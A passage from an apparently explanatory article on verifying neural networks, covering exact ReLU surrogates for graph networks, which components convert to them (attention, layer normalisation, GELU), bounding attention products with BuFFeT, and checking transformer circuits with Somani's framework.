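A max-pooling layer then takes the maximum of the first two entries for node 0 and passes on the third for node 1. The update leaves these values unchanged, so the surrogate outputs (max(s₀, s₁), s₁).

Some tools accept only affine and ReLU layers. For these, the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) replaces the pooling layer. With a = s₀ and b = s₁, the surrogate becomes

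```
first matrix  ⎡ 1  −1 ⎤     then ReLU,     then second matrix  ⎡ 1  1 ⎤
              ⎣ 0   1 ⎦                                        ⎣ 0  1 ⎦
```

For (0, 1), where only node 1 is visited, the first matrix gives (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), and the second matrix gives (1, 1), so the search has reached node 0. For (1, 0), the three results are all (1, 0), so node 1 stays unvisited, which is correct because there is no edge from 0 to 1.

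This version works only if s₁ is never negative, because s₁ has to pass through the ReLU layer unchanged. If s₁ could be negative, a third neuron computing ReLU(−s₁) would make it recoverable, and the surrogate would then be Bollig's three-neuron maximum network with s₁ as a second output. A node with k incoming edges needs k − 1 of these pairwise maximum steps for each message entry, since max(a, b, c) = max(max(a, b), c).

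### Two layers with a mean

The next example has three nodes with one number each, edges 1→0 and 2→0, and a self-loop at every node. Messages are again the senders' numbers, but each node takes the mean, z, of the messages it receives. The first layer's update is ReLU(2z − 1) and the second layer's is ReLU(2z).

Node 0 averages all three numbers, while nodes 1 and 2 hear only from themselves. Gathering, sending and averaging are all affine, so they merge into one matrix M. The update begins with another affine map, which merges into it as well. What remains is a matrix W = 2M and a vector b:

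```
    ⎡ 1/3  1/3  1/3 ⎤         ⎡ 2/3  2/3  2/3 ⎤         ⎡ −1 ⎤
M = ⎢  0    1    0  ⎥     W = ⎢  0    2    0  ⎥     b = ⎢ −1 ⎥
    ⎣  0    0    1  ⎦         ⎣  0    0    2  ⎦         ⎣ −1 ⎦
```

The whole surrogate is h = ReLU(Wx + b) followed by y = ReLU(Wh).

For the input x = (1, 0.5, 0.6), Wx is (1.4, 1, 1.2), and adding b gives (0.4, 0, 0.2). ReLU leaves these hidden values unchanged. Then Wh is (0.4, 0, 0.4), so the output at node 0 is 0.4. Running the graph network directly gives the same numbers. Node 0's first mean is 2.1/3 = 0.7, which the update turns into 0.4, and its second mean is 0.6/3 = 0.2, which again becomes 0.4.

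The matrices also make it possible to read off what the network does near this input. As long as h₀ and h₂ are on and x₁ is at most 0.5, which keeps h₁ at 0, the output at node 0 is

y₀ = (4/9)x₀ + (4/9)x₁ + (16/9)x₂ − 4/3

Node 2 has four times the weight of node 0 itself, because its number reaches the output through both h₀ and h₂. This isn't obvious from the rule "take the mean of the neighbours", which gives all the neighbours equal weight. A property of the surrogate can refer directly to such a region and formula.

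(On a computer, the last digit of a result may differ, because the surrogate multiplies by a rounded weight where the original adds the numbers and divides by 3.)

### Gaps in the proof, and how to close them

The layers fit together in both examples, but the general proof depends on a lemma that several feedforward networks with the same number of layers can be run in parallel as one network. To prove it, Nguyen and colleagues show that each combined layer assigns exactly one output to every input, and conclude from this that it must be an affine, ReLU or max-pooling layer. They treat the variables of the parallel networks as distinct and don't discuss what happens if one network has an affine layer where another has a ReLU, though both issues matter in a graph network.

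Messages can share inputs. For example, if edges lead from nodes 1 and 2 to node 0, both messages may depend on x₀. This is not a problem in an affine layer, where several rows of a matrix can use the same column, or in max pooling, where groups may overlap. But the definition requires a ReLU layer to have as many outputs as inputs, so two message networks that both begin by applying ReLU to x₀ can't share a single x₀. The gathering step therefore gives each network its own copy.

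*Exponential ReLU Neural Network Approximation Rates for Point and Edge Singularities* (2020) gives separate constructions for combining smaller ReLU networks in parallel, one for networks with a common input and one for networks with distinct inputs. A lemma in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) covers the case needed for message passing, in which several networks of equal depth each read selected entries of one input vector.

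The algorithm computes each node's features once per layer and copies only the results. If it instead copied all the preceding computation for each message, a node's features would depend on 4³ = 64 copies of input features after three layers with four incoming edges per node, and on 256 after a fourth layer.

Layers of different types are the more serious gap. The copies of one message network always match, since they have the same layers in the same order. But a node's own features also have to get past the message network to reach the update, and edge features have to survive until the next message-passing layer. In graphs with several kinds of edge, each kind may have its own message network, perhaps of a different depth. Some values must therefore pass unchanged through a layer that is busy transforming others. An affine layer can do this with a row containing a single 1, and a max-pooling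 layer with a group of one. A ReLU layer would erase negative values, so the surrogate carries x as a pair, as in an unrolled recurrent network:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that ReLU can reproduce the identity exactly, whereas most activation functions can only approximate it. With only an approximate identity, the theorem could no longer claim equality after the repair.

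A small network shows both repairs at work. Let the message from j to i be ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), let the aggregation be the sum, and let the update add the result to xᵢ. With edges 1→0 and 2→0, node 0's new value is

x₀ + ReLU(x₁ − x₀) + ReLU(x₂ − x₀)

Both messages use x₀, and so does the update that follows. The surrogate's first affine layer computes the four values x₁ − x₀, x₂ − x₀, x₀ and −x₀. After the ReLU layer, the last affine layer adds the first three and subtracts the fourth. For (−2, 1, −5), the four values are 3, −3, −2 and 2. ReLU turns them into 3, 0, 0 and 2, so the surrogate returns the correct result, 3 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 1. Without −x₀, the result would have been 3, because ReLU turns x₀ = −2 into 0.

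The same method handles any mixture. Suppose a combined layer applies affine maps to some values, ReLU to others and max pooling to the rest. Four ordinary layers can replace it:

- an affine layer, which carries out the affine maps and prepares the pairs x and −x;
- a ReLU layer;
- an affine layer, which takes the differences;
- a max-pooling layer, in which every value that needs no pooling forms a group of one.

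If the parallel networks differ in depth, identity layers can extend the shallower ones to match the deepest. *Efficient approximation of high-dimensional functions with neural networks* (2019) describes how to arrange these layers so that the total number of parameters stays proportional to the sum of the individual networks' parameter counts.

Sälzer and Lange had already used a similar conversion, for networks with sum aggregation, as a step in a proof about which properties an algorithm can decide. They build the combined layer explicitly and insert identity networks to carry the features. They print the identity as ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which is wrong for negative x because the outer ReLU turns negative values into 0. Their theorem still holds, because the outer ReLU can be removed and the next affine layer can compute the difference.

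Without self-loops, a node may have no incoming edges, in which case the mean would divide by zero and the maximum would be taken over an empty set. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention this case in their proof, though they avoid it in their worked example by adding self-loops. If the original network returns a fixed value such as 0 for an empty neighbourhood, the surrogate can do the same with a row of zeros.

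With these additions, which are all exact, the theorem holds for the whole class. The repaired surrogate also keeps the original's inner neurons. Each of its ReLUs is a copy, for a particular edge or node, of a ReLU in the message or update network, except for the neurons that only carry values or compute maxima. A condition on inner neurons can therefore be interpreted in the original network too.

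### How large the surrogate becomes

A graph network uses the same weights at every node, so its own size doesn't depend on the graph. The surrogate's size does. If the message network has r ReLUs, the update network has u, and there are L message-passing layers, the surrogate has

L · (m·r + n·u)

Not counting ReLUs that carry values, mean and sum aggregation add no ReLUs. For each node and each message entry, maximum aggregation adds one fewer comparison than the node has incoming edges.

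The largest structure that Nguyen and colleagues report has 3 nodes and 7 edges, and their largest networks for imitating graph algorithms have 3 layers and 8 features. Suppose such a network runs on that structure, its message and update networks have 8 ReLUs each, and a message has 8 entries. The surrogate then has 3 × (7 × 8 + 3 × 8) = 240 ReLUs. If the aggregation is the maximum and every node has an incoming edge, the surrogate also needs 3 × 8 × (7 − 3) = 96 comparisons, for a total of 336 two-way choices, which is more than an ACAS Xu network has.

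Carrying a value past a ReLU layer takes up to two extra neurons, but these need not make the search harder. A feature that comes out of a ReLU is never negative, so one neuron is enough to carry it, and that neuron is always on. If the precondition guarantees that x is at least −c, the surrogate can carry x as ReLU(x + c) − c, and this neuron is also always on.

Many graph networks use a simpler layer, in which the message is the sender's features and the update is a single affine map followed by an activation. *WL meet VC* (2023), a theoretical study of how well graph networks generalise, writes this layer as

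h′ᵥ = σ( W₁hᵥ + W₂ · (sum of hᵤ over the neighbours u of v) + b )

up to the order of multiplication. On a fixed graph, the whole layer is one affine map followed by σ. Its matrix is an n × n grid of blocks, with W₁ on the diagonal, W₂ wherever two nodes are neighbours, and zeros elsewhere. With d features per node, each block has d² entries. The table gives the resulting sizes for a network with three layers and eight features, with σ = ReLU and without counting biases or a final readout. The original network has 384 weights in every row.

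| Nodes | Directed edges | ReLUs | Non-zero weights | Weights if the tool stores zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 72 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| 30 | 120 | 720 | 28,800 | 172,800 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 288,000 | 17,280,000 |

Doubling the number of features doubles the ReLUs and quadruples the weights. Each further layer adds the same number of ReLUs and weights. Nonlinear messages need their own ReLUs for every edge. A densely connected graph then needs many more ReLUs than a sparse one, because the number of edges can grow with the square of the number of nodes.

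Depth causes separate problems. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied Decima, the scheduler that analysts also checked with Marabou. Unrolling its message passing on a fixed graph typically gave networks of more than 100 layers, while they describe existing verifiers as designed for fewer than 20. Decima passes messages through the stages of a job in order, and each step applies two feedforward networks, so the depth grows quickly. Each step also adds the node's original features to the result, so the converted network must also carry those features through the intervening layers. Wu and colleagues warn that the imprecision of bounds computed layer by layer can grow exponentially with depth.

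An analyst who cares about only one node can leave out much of this. In their 2022 proposal, Nguyen and colleagues computed the last layer only for the target node. In the mean example, this reduces the second matrix to its first row. Each earlier layer needs only the nodes whose messages can reach the target through the remaining layers.

### One surrogate for each structure

Adding a node to the mean example changes its matrices. Suppose a node 3 with the number 0 and a self-loop sends a message to node 0. Node 0 now averages four numbers, so the first row of W changes from three entries of 2/3 to four entries of 1/2. With the other inputs unchanged, node 0's hidden value falls from 0.4 to 0.05 and its output from 0.4 to 0.125. The old surrogate would still output 0.4 for node 0, which is wrong for the new graph.

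Renaming a graph's nodes doesn't require a new surrogate, because it only reorders the inputs and outputs. Graphs that differ in more than node names each need their own, and there are a great many of them. Sälzer and Lange consider networks that classify a single node in an undirected graph where no node has more than d neighbours. They show that a network with k layers gives the same output on the original graph as on some tree of depth k, built by following the edges outwards from that node. To check a property whose precondition constrains only nodes within k steps of the classified node, their algorithm converts the network once for every possible tree and runs a verifier on each surrogate. For d = 3, counting the trees gives 20 of depth at most 2, 286 of depth at most 3 and 52,394 of depth at most 4. Because the number of trees is always finite, the procedure shows that verification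 is possible in principle, but Sälzer and Lange call it naive.

GNN-Infer avoids this by converting the network on only a few small, influential structures. Each surrogate matches the network exactly on its structure, but a solver cannot use these surrogates to find behaviour that appears only on other structures.

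## Which architectures can be converted

GNN-Infer's conversion doesn't cover graph attention networks, because they multiply computed values. More generally, a conversion to a feedforward network can fail for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

- **Shape.** The original function may be curved or have jumps. No network of affine, ReLU and max-pooling layers then equals it on a whole region, so any surrogate is an approximation unless someone changes the model.
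- **Size.** An exact surrogate may exist but be too large to build or check, as with a recurrent network unrolled over hundreds of steps. Analysing smaller inputs or using an over-approximation can help.
- **Solver.** The surrogate may be easy to write down, but the chosen solver may lack an operation it needs. An analyst can then rewrite the operation in terms the solver accepts, or switch to another solver.

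### The functions that ReLU networks compute

Networks of affine and ReLU layers compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions with finitely many pieces. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) defines a function as piecewise linear if a feedforward network can represent it.

One direction is simple. Affine maps and ReLU are continuous and piecewise linear, and composing such functions gives another one. The converse relies on the fact that every continuous piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minimums of its affine pieces, and ReLUs can compute maximums and minimums. For example, take a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. Its pieces are 0, x and 2 − x, and

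f(x) = max(0, min(x, 2 − x)) = ReLU(x − ReLU(2x − 2))

At x = 1.5, the inner ReLU gives 1 and the outer one gives 0.5, as it should.

The result does not specify the size of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of networks built as such combinations of maximums and minimums. These networks naturally have several parallel paths. Because many tools accept only fully connected networks, the benchmark's designer stacked the paths into single layers, which filled the matrices with zeros. The largest network has 67 million parameters and only two inputs.

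Exact conversion to a ReLU network also requires a continuous function. In another benchmark, networks that recognise traffic signs contain neurons that output only −1 or 1. A ReLU network can approximate the jump between these values with a steep slope, but its output still passes through the values in between.

The restriction to piecewise-linear functions applies when inputs range over a region, but not when they come from a finite set. If x and y can each be only 0 or 1, their product is exactly ReLU(x + y − 1). If only x is limited to 0 and 1, while y lies anywhere between 0 and M, then xy = ReLU(y − M(1 − x)). However, solvers usually search the points between 0 and 1 as well. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, which encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, excludes these points by adding a second output that is positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1. The property requires this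 output to be at most 0.

### Layers that convert exactly

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is an affine map whose matrix repeats the same few weights in every row. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, but its matrix for a 32×32 image with a border of zeros has 1,048,576 entries, of which 8,836 are non-zero. The conversion is exact, but a tool that accepts convolutions directly uses much less memory.

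Batch normalisation rescales each value x to

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

During training, the mean μ and variance σ² come from the current batch of examples. At inference time, they are constants, so the formula is affine. If μ = 2, the square root is 2, γ = 3 and β = 1, it becomes y = 1.5x − 2, which merges into a neighbouring affine layer.

Max pooling is already one of the permitted layer types. A residual link adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so the surrogate carries that input past the ReLUs in between. It does the same with a node's own features in a graph network. Recurrent networks with ReLUs can be converted exactly for any fixed sequence length.

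A graph convolutional network (GCN) multiplies a message from node j to node i by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ count the nodes' edges, including self-loops. On a fixed graph these factors are constants, such as 1/√6 for nodes with two and three edges. If edge weights are inputs, the network typically replaces the counts with sums of weights. The layer is then no longer affine, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

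GraphSAGE is a family of graph networks with several ways of aggregating messages. The versions that use a mean or a maximum convert exactly, but a version that feeds the messages through a gated recurrent network does not. Some implementations also rescale each node's feature vector to length 1, and that step does not convert exactly either. Nguyen and colleagues tested GNN-Infer on GCN and GraphSAGE networks trained on two real citation datasets, Cora and PubMed.

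### Why multiplication gets in the way

Multiplying a value by a trained weight is affine because the weight is constant, but several common architectures also multiply two values that both depend on the input. No ReLU network can equal such a product xy on a region where both factors vary freely, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has only finitely many slopes. When y = x, for example, the product is x², whose slope changes at every point.

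Gated recurrent networks use them to control memory. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the memory at step t is

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where g is the new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The network computes the gates with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and passes the new content and the stored memory through tanh, a similar curve. Replacing both curves with straight segments would not make the network piecewise linear, because the gates would still multiply the memory and the new content.

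A graph attention network gives each neighbour's message a weight that depends on the features of both nodes. It computes a score for each edge with an affine map and a leaky ReLU, which converts exactly. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Exponentials and division are both curved, and the network then multiplies the resulting weights by the messages.

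Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, also multiply computed quantities together. Each position in the text produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which multiply the values. Theorists often study a simpler version called hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. This removes the exponentials in softmax, but Lin and Barcelo's definition still computes scores as dot products. Selecting a single position also makes the output discontinuous. If the two highest-scoring positions have the values 0 and 1, a tiny change in their scores can switch the output from one to the other.

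Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, calculating both from the current input. For a vector (a, b), the deviations from the mean are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The result is (1, −1) if a is larger and (−1, 1) if b is larger, so the function jumps where a = b. In practice, designers add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which turns the jump into a steep curve.

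The activation function GELU, which many transformers use in place of ReLU, is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is curved, but it is easy to approximate with straight segments because it depends on only one variable. Segments of width 0.1 stay within 0.001 of it.

| Component | Surrogate | Reason, or a change that makes it exact |
|---|---|---|
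| Convolution | Exact | Affine |
| Max pooling | Exact | Permitted layer |
| Residual link | Exact | Carry the earlier value forward |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Exact | Affine, with constant mean and variance |
| ReLU recurrence | Exact for each length | Unroll |
| Gated recurrence | Approximate only | Exact for each length after replacing the gates with constants and tanh with a piecewise-linear function |
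| GCN | Exact for each graph | Factors depend only on the edges |
| GraphSAGE with mean or maximum | Exact for each graph | Affine or max pooling |
| Graph attention | Approximate only | Exact after replacing attention weights with constants |
| Softmax attention | Approximate only | Exact after replacing attention weights with constants |
| Layer normalisation | Approximate only | Exact after switching to batch normalisation, or omitting the division |
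| GELU | Approximate only | Exact after switching to ReLU |

The changes in the last column produce a different network. It usually needs retraining, and a proof about it may not hold for the original. Replacing attention weights with constants is a drastic change, because the network then combines information across positions in the same proportions for every input.

### Approximating a product with ReLUs

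A ReLU network can approximate a product as closely as needed on a bounded region. The identity

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

reduces the problem to squares, which have only one variable each. Divide the number line into cells of width h, and let S(t) be the function that equals t² at the grid points and follows a straight line between them. On the cell from a to a + h,

S(t) − t² = (t − a)(a + h − t)

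This error is 0 at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is h²/4. Write E(t) for it, so that E(t) always lies between 0 and h²/4. Replacing each square by S gives the approximation

p(x, y) = ½[S(x + y) − S(x) − S(y)]

whose error is

p(x, y) − xy = ½[E(x + y) − E(x) − E(y)]

The right-hand side is between ½(0 − h²/4 − h²/4) = −h²/4 and ½ · h²/4 = h²/8, so the approximation is within h²/4 of the true product.

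The error can reach its lower limit. For example, when h = 1 and x = y = ½, S(1) = 1 and S(½) = ½, so p is 0 while the product is ¼. If the grid points are the multiples of h, the error is never positive, so adding the constant h²/8 to p halves the largest possible error.

The slope of S increases by 2h at each grid point, so S needs one ReLU for every grid point inside its range. With h = 0.1 and x and y between −1 and 1, that means 19 ReLUs for x², 19 for y² and 39 for (x + y)², since x + y ranges from −2 to 2. These 77 ReLUs keep the error within 0.0025. Halving h roughly doubles the number of ReLUs and divides the error bound by four.

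Converting attention in this way can make the size of the network an obstacle. For a text of ten tokens, with 64 entries in each query and key, all between −1 and 1, a single attention component needs 64 products to score each of the 100 pairs of positions, or 6,400 in total. Even if the surrogate computes the square of each query and key entry only once, it needs about 274,000 ReLUs for these scores. The errors of the 64 products in a dot product can add up to 0.16. Transformers usually divide the score by the square root of the vector length, which is 8 here, and this reduces the error to 0.02. The surrogate would still have to approximate the softmax and the products with the values, and later layers could magnify the errors.

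A deeper network can compute the same S with far fewer ReLUs. For t between 0 and 1, let T(t) = 2t − 4·ReLU(t − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Then

t² ≈ t − T(t)/4 − T(T(t))/16 − …

and each additional term halves h. Ten terms give 1,024 cells with only ten ReLUs that can switch on or off, where a single layer would need 1,023. But each cell still has its own slope, so a solver that splits on every ReLU may have to consider all 1,024 cases.

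### What the solvers accept

An analyst can avoid this construction if the solver handles multiplication itself. The study that supplied GNN-Infer's real-world networks used GCN, GraphSAGE and graph attention, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only the first two because their solver, Marabou, did not support the quadratic operation in graph attention. They could not work around this with an exact ReLU surrogate, because graph attention has none.

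That limitation applies to the version of Marabou that Nguyen and colleagues used. The tool did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition, so the competitions don't show which operations it handles now. Its developers contributed a benchmark with sigmoids as well as ReLUs, which suggests that they no longer consider only piecewise-linear networks.

Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the seven tools that entered in 2025. Four of these descriptions list in some detail what the tool can analyse.

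| Tool | Place in 2025 | Networks | Nonlinear functions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer, general computation graphs | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, max pooling |
| PyRAT | 3 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
| NNV | 5 | Feedforward, convolutional, image segmentation, recurrent, neural differential equations | None named |
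| nnenum | 6 | ReLU networks, including convolutional layers | ReLU |

A verifier may accept an operation but fail to decide some properties that involve it. PyRAT's developers promise a definite answer, given enough time, only for ReLU networks. For other functions, PyRAT encloses the possible outputs in a larger set, and the result may be inconclusive. α,β-CROWN also encloses outputs, but it can tighten the enclosure by splitting the range of a curved function into smaller intervals, as other solvers split a ReLU into on and off.

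One competition benchmark tests this support on two transformer image classifiers, each with two or three layers, three attention heads (parallel attention components) per layer, and about 70,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The classifiers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the property to be verified is robustness to changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value. The overview of the 25 benchmarks lists no recurrent or graph networks, so the 2025 results do not test the claims of support for recurrent networks.

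Sometimes the language for stating properties is the obstacle. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, could not directly express a condition that compares a network's output with a formula in its inputs. One benchmark therefore added a residual link that copies the inputs to the output, followed by an affine layer that computes the comparison. Another, on electrical power grids, moved the sines and cosines in its property into the network. This makes the property easy to write, but the solver then has to handle trigonometric layers.

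### Using ReLUs to bound attention

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses ReLUs to bound the products in attention instead of approximating them. Its method, BuFFeT, produces an over-approximation, so a property may hold even when the proof fails.

Suppose that earlier calculations guarantee that x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then (x − a)(d − y) and (b − x)(y − c) can't be negative. Multiplying them out gives two upper bounds on the product:

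xy ≤ dx + ay − ad  and  xy ≤ cx + by − bc

Each is a plane above the curved surface xy. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the bounds are xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, where the product is 0.18, they give 0.9 and 0.2, so the second plane is tighter. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.9, the first is tighter. Liu and colleagues' baseline, a method Shi and colleagues introduced in 2020, always uses the first plane.

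Using the smaller bound at every point would be better, and a single ReLU can express it:

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

On this square, a single plane can exceed the product by as much as 1, while the minimum of the two planes exceeds it by at most ¼. The lower bounds xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ x + y − 1 combine in the same way, giving xy ≥ ReLU(x + y − 1).

Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially through the layers. BuFFeT therefore replaces ReLU(z) with a straight line αz, where α is between 0 and 1. This line is never above ReLU(z), so subtracting it keeps the upper bound valid:

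xy ≤ x − α(x − y) = (1 − α)x + αy

Setting α = 0 gives the baseline's plane, α = 1 gives the other plane, and values in between give a mixture. Every α gives a correct bound, so a poor choice can only make the result less precise. Verification researchers have developed techniques for choosing such slopes in ordinary ReLU networks, and Liu and colleagues adapt two of them.

The quicker version, r-BuFFeT, sets α based on the range of the ReLU's input. It sets α to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. The published formulas compute this range from the same intervals for x and y that define the planes, so it always extends by (b − a)(d − c) in both directions, a case the rule doesn't cover. The rule can determine α only if the range comes from more precise information, such as how x and y both depend on the transformer's input. Since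 r-BuFFeT's results differ from the baseline's, the software presumably uses such information or has a way of breaking ties.

The slower version, o-BuFFeT, treats all the α values as adjustable parameters. It calculates a lower bound on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, then uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, to adjust the α values to raise this bound. A positive bound proves the property, so the search can stop once it finds one.

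Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify film or business reviews as positive or negative. For each of two datasets, SST and Yelp, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and a four-layer TinyBERT, a compact language model. They ran 140 tasks on each model. In each task, they changed the vector that represents a single word and searched for the largest change, ε, for which they could prove the classification stays the same.

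For one-layer models, both versions proved about the same ε as the baseline, but the gains increased with depth. On six-layer models, r-BuFFeT's ε was up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT's was up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT, the quicker version, did worse than the baseline on some tasks, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one.

| Model and dataset | Baseline (seconds per task) | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
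|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 6 layers, SST | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

Across all ten models, r-BuFFeT took between 1.1 and 1.7 times as long as the baseline, while o-BuFFeT took between 33 and 97 times as long. Part of this extra time comes from starting with random α values, which can give worse bounds than the baseline. In one example, o-BuFFeT needed about 600 rounds of adjustment to match the baseline's bounds. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's values in future.

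The gain was more modest in a smaller test on the three-layer SST model. With ε held constant, o-BuFFeT's bound on the dot products improved the guaranteed margin by an average of 0.46% over the baseline. A tighter bound on softmax, which Wei and colleagues had developed separately, improved it by 1.18%, and the two bounds together improved it by 1.61%.

The standard transformers in these tests also left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, so the method did not have to bound that step. The vectors within distance ε of a word's vector may include few that represent actual words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their guarantees mean in practice for text, and suggest combining the method with techniques that build the input region around real word substitutions.

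## Making one transformer circuit checkable

Because attention is hard to convert, some researchers verify only the part of a transformer that performs a particular task. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and the feedforward blocks between them (called MLPs), and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that they keep when they remove the rest. To run a circuit on its own, they must replace each removed component's output with some value. Choosing these values is called patching, and the simplest choice is zero.

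A circuit is a surrogate for the full model and may match it on only some inputs. In the three-neuron maximum network, for example, a circuit that keeps only h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and sets the other two neurons to 0 outputs 0.8 for the input (0.3, 0.8), as the full network does. For (0.8, 0.3), it outputs 0.3, while the full network outputs 0.8.

### Three ways to check a circuit

Somani's Verifiable Transformers framework (2026) turns claims about circuits into statements that a solver can check. Its main task is quote closing, in which the model must choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a string. In a second task, the model matches types of bracket. Only the scores of the candidate closing tokens count, so a circuit can pass even if the full model would score some other token higher.

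The framework has three settings:

- **Encode the circuit directly.** This works for small circuits. Somani verified both tasks this way on a model of about 8,000 parameters, with 128 inputs per task.
- **Check an external surrogate.** A small ReLU network learns to reproduce the circuit's answers. A search proposes a short symbolic program as an explanation, and a solver looks for an input on which the program and the ReLU network disagree.
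- **Install a program in the model.** A symbolic rule replaces the part of an attention head that decides where to look, and the solver checks the modified circuit.

Somani tried the external surrogate on circuits from an earlier study of transformers with mostly zero weights. For both the bracket and quote tasks, the proposed program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver confirmed the bracket program on the whole bounded domain but showed that the quote program, though a sensible way to do the task, did not match the circuit. Given an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark, the program output a double quote, while the surrogate and the original circuit both output a single quote.

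### What an installed program changes

An installed program chooses positions from the tokens and their order, for example by selecting the opening quote, instead of computing attention weights from queries and keys. This choice is fixed for a given prompt, so the head performs a linear operation. If the program selects position 2, the head outputs a constant matrix times the vector at that position.

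The MLPs in Somani's model use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. This function is piecewise linear, so once the attention choices are fixed, the whole computation is piecewise linear too, provided that no layer normalisation remains. Filling in the prompt's numbers also determines the sign of every LeakyReLU input. The verifier computes these signs with exact fractions, selects the matching linear pieces and reduces the circuit to a single formula.

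The original attention used sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. For two scores a and b, the first weight is (1 + a − b)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The scores are still products, which made a general encoding intractable at the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For a fixed prompt, one could in principle also evaluate sparsemax attention with exact fractions. The program is needed only if the values entering the attention head can vary, but it also makes the head's rule readable.

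### Four properties and a radius

| Property | What the verifier establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit chooses the same candidate as a reference program |
| Invariance | Changing content that is irrelevant to the task doesn't change the choice |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Small changes to the final internal vector don't change the choice |

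Only robustness concerns infinitely many values. Let r be the final vector, which the output layer turns into a score wₜ · r + cₜ for each candidate token t. Suppose that the circuit prefers token a to token b by a margin m. If a disturbance d is added to r, the new margin is

m + (wₐ − w_b) · d

If each entry of d lies between −ε and ε, the worst disturbance gives every entry the size ε and the sign opposite to that of the matching entry of wₐ − w_b. This reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries, which is the L1 norm. The choice is therefore safe as long as

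ε < m / ‖wₐ − w_b‖₁

For example, if wₐ − w_b = (1, −1, 1) and the margin is 0.06, the radius is 0.06/3 = 0.02. The disturbance (−0.02, 0.02, −0.02) produces a tie, so the bound can't be improved. With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest such quotient over all rivals.

The formula requires no search, but it covers only disturbances that occur after the circuit has finished computing. It does not cover changes to the prompt or to the vectors that enter the first MLP.

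### Building a circuit at GPT-2 scale

Somani started from a GPT-2-scale model trained with sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Over 5,000 steps of further training, Somani replaced all 25 layer normalisations with affine maps that use a fixed standard deviation, then merged these maps into the neighbouring layers. The model's loss on ordinary web text rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056.

Finding a small circuit that was always right was harder. Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts, tested them on another, then added those test prompts to the selection set and tried again.

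| Prompts for selection | New test prompts | Correct, quote circuit | Correct, bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, but only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Since the two tasks are nearly the same apart from their symbols, Somani attributes the difference to how the model distributes each behaviour, not to task difficulty.

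Somani then stopped trying to generalise to new prompts and made the 1,280 prompts from the last round the declared domain, half of them for each type of quote. He replaced the attention choices of two heads in the quote circuit with programs. Retraining the whole model eventually produced the right answers, but removing both programs together changed none of its decisions, because the model was using another route. Somani therefore froze all the other parameters and adjusted only the matrices through which the two program heads read and write.

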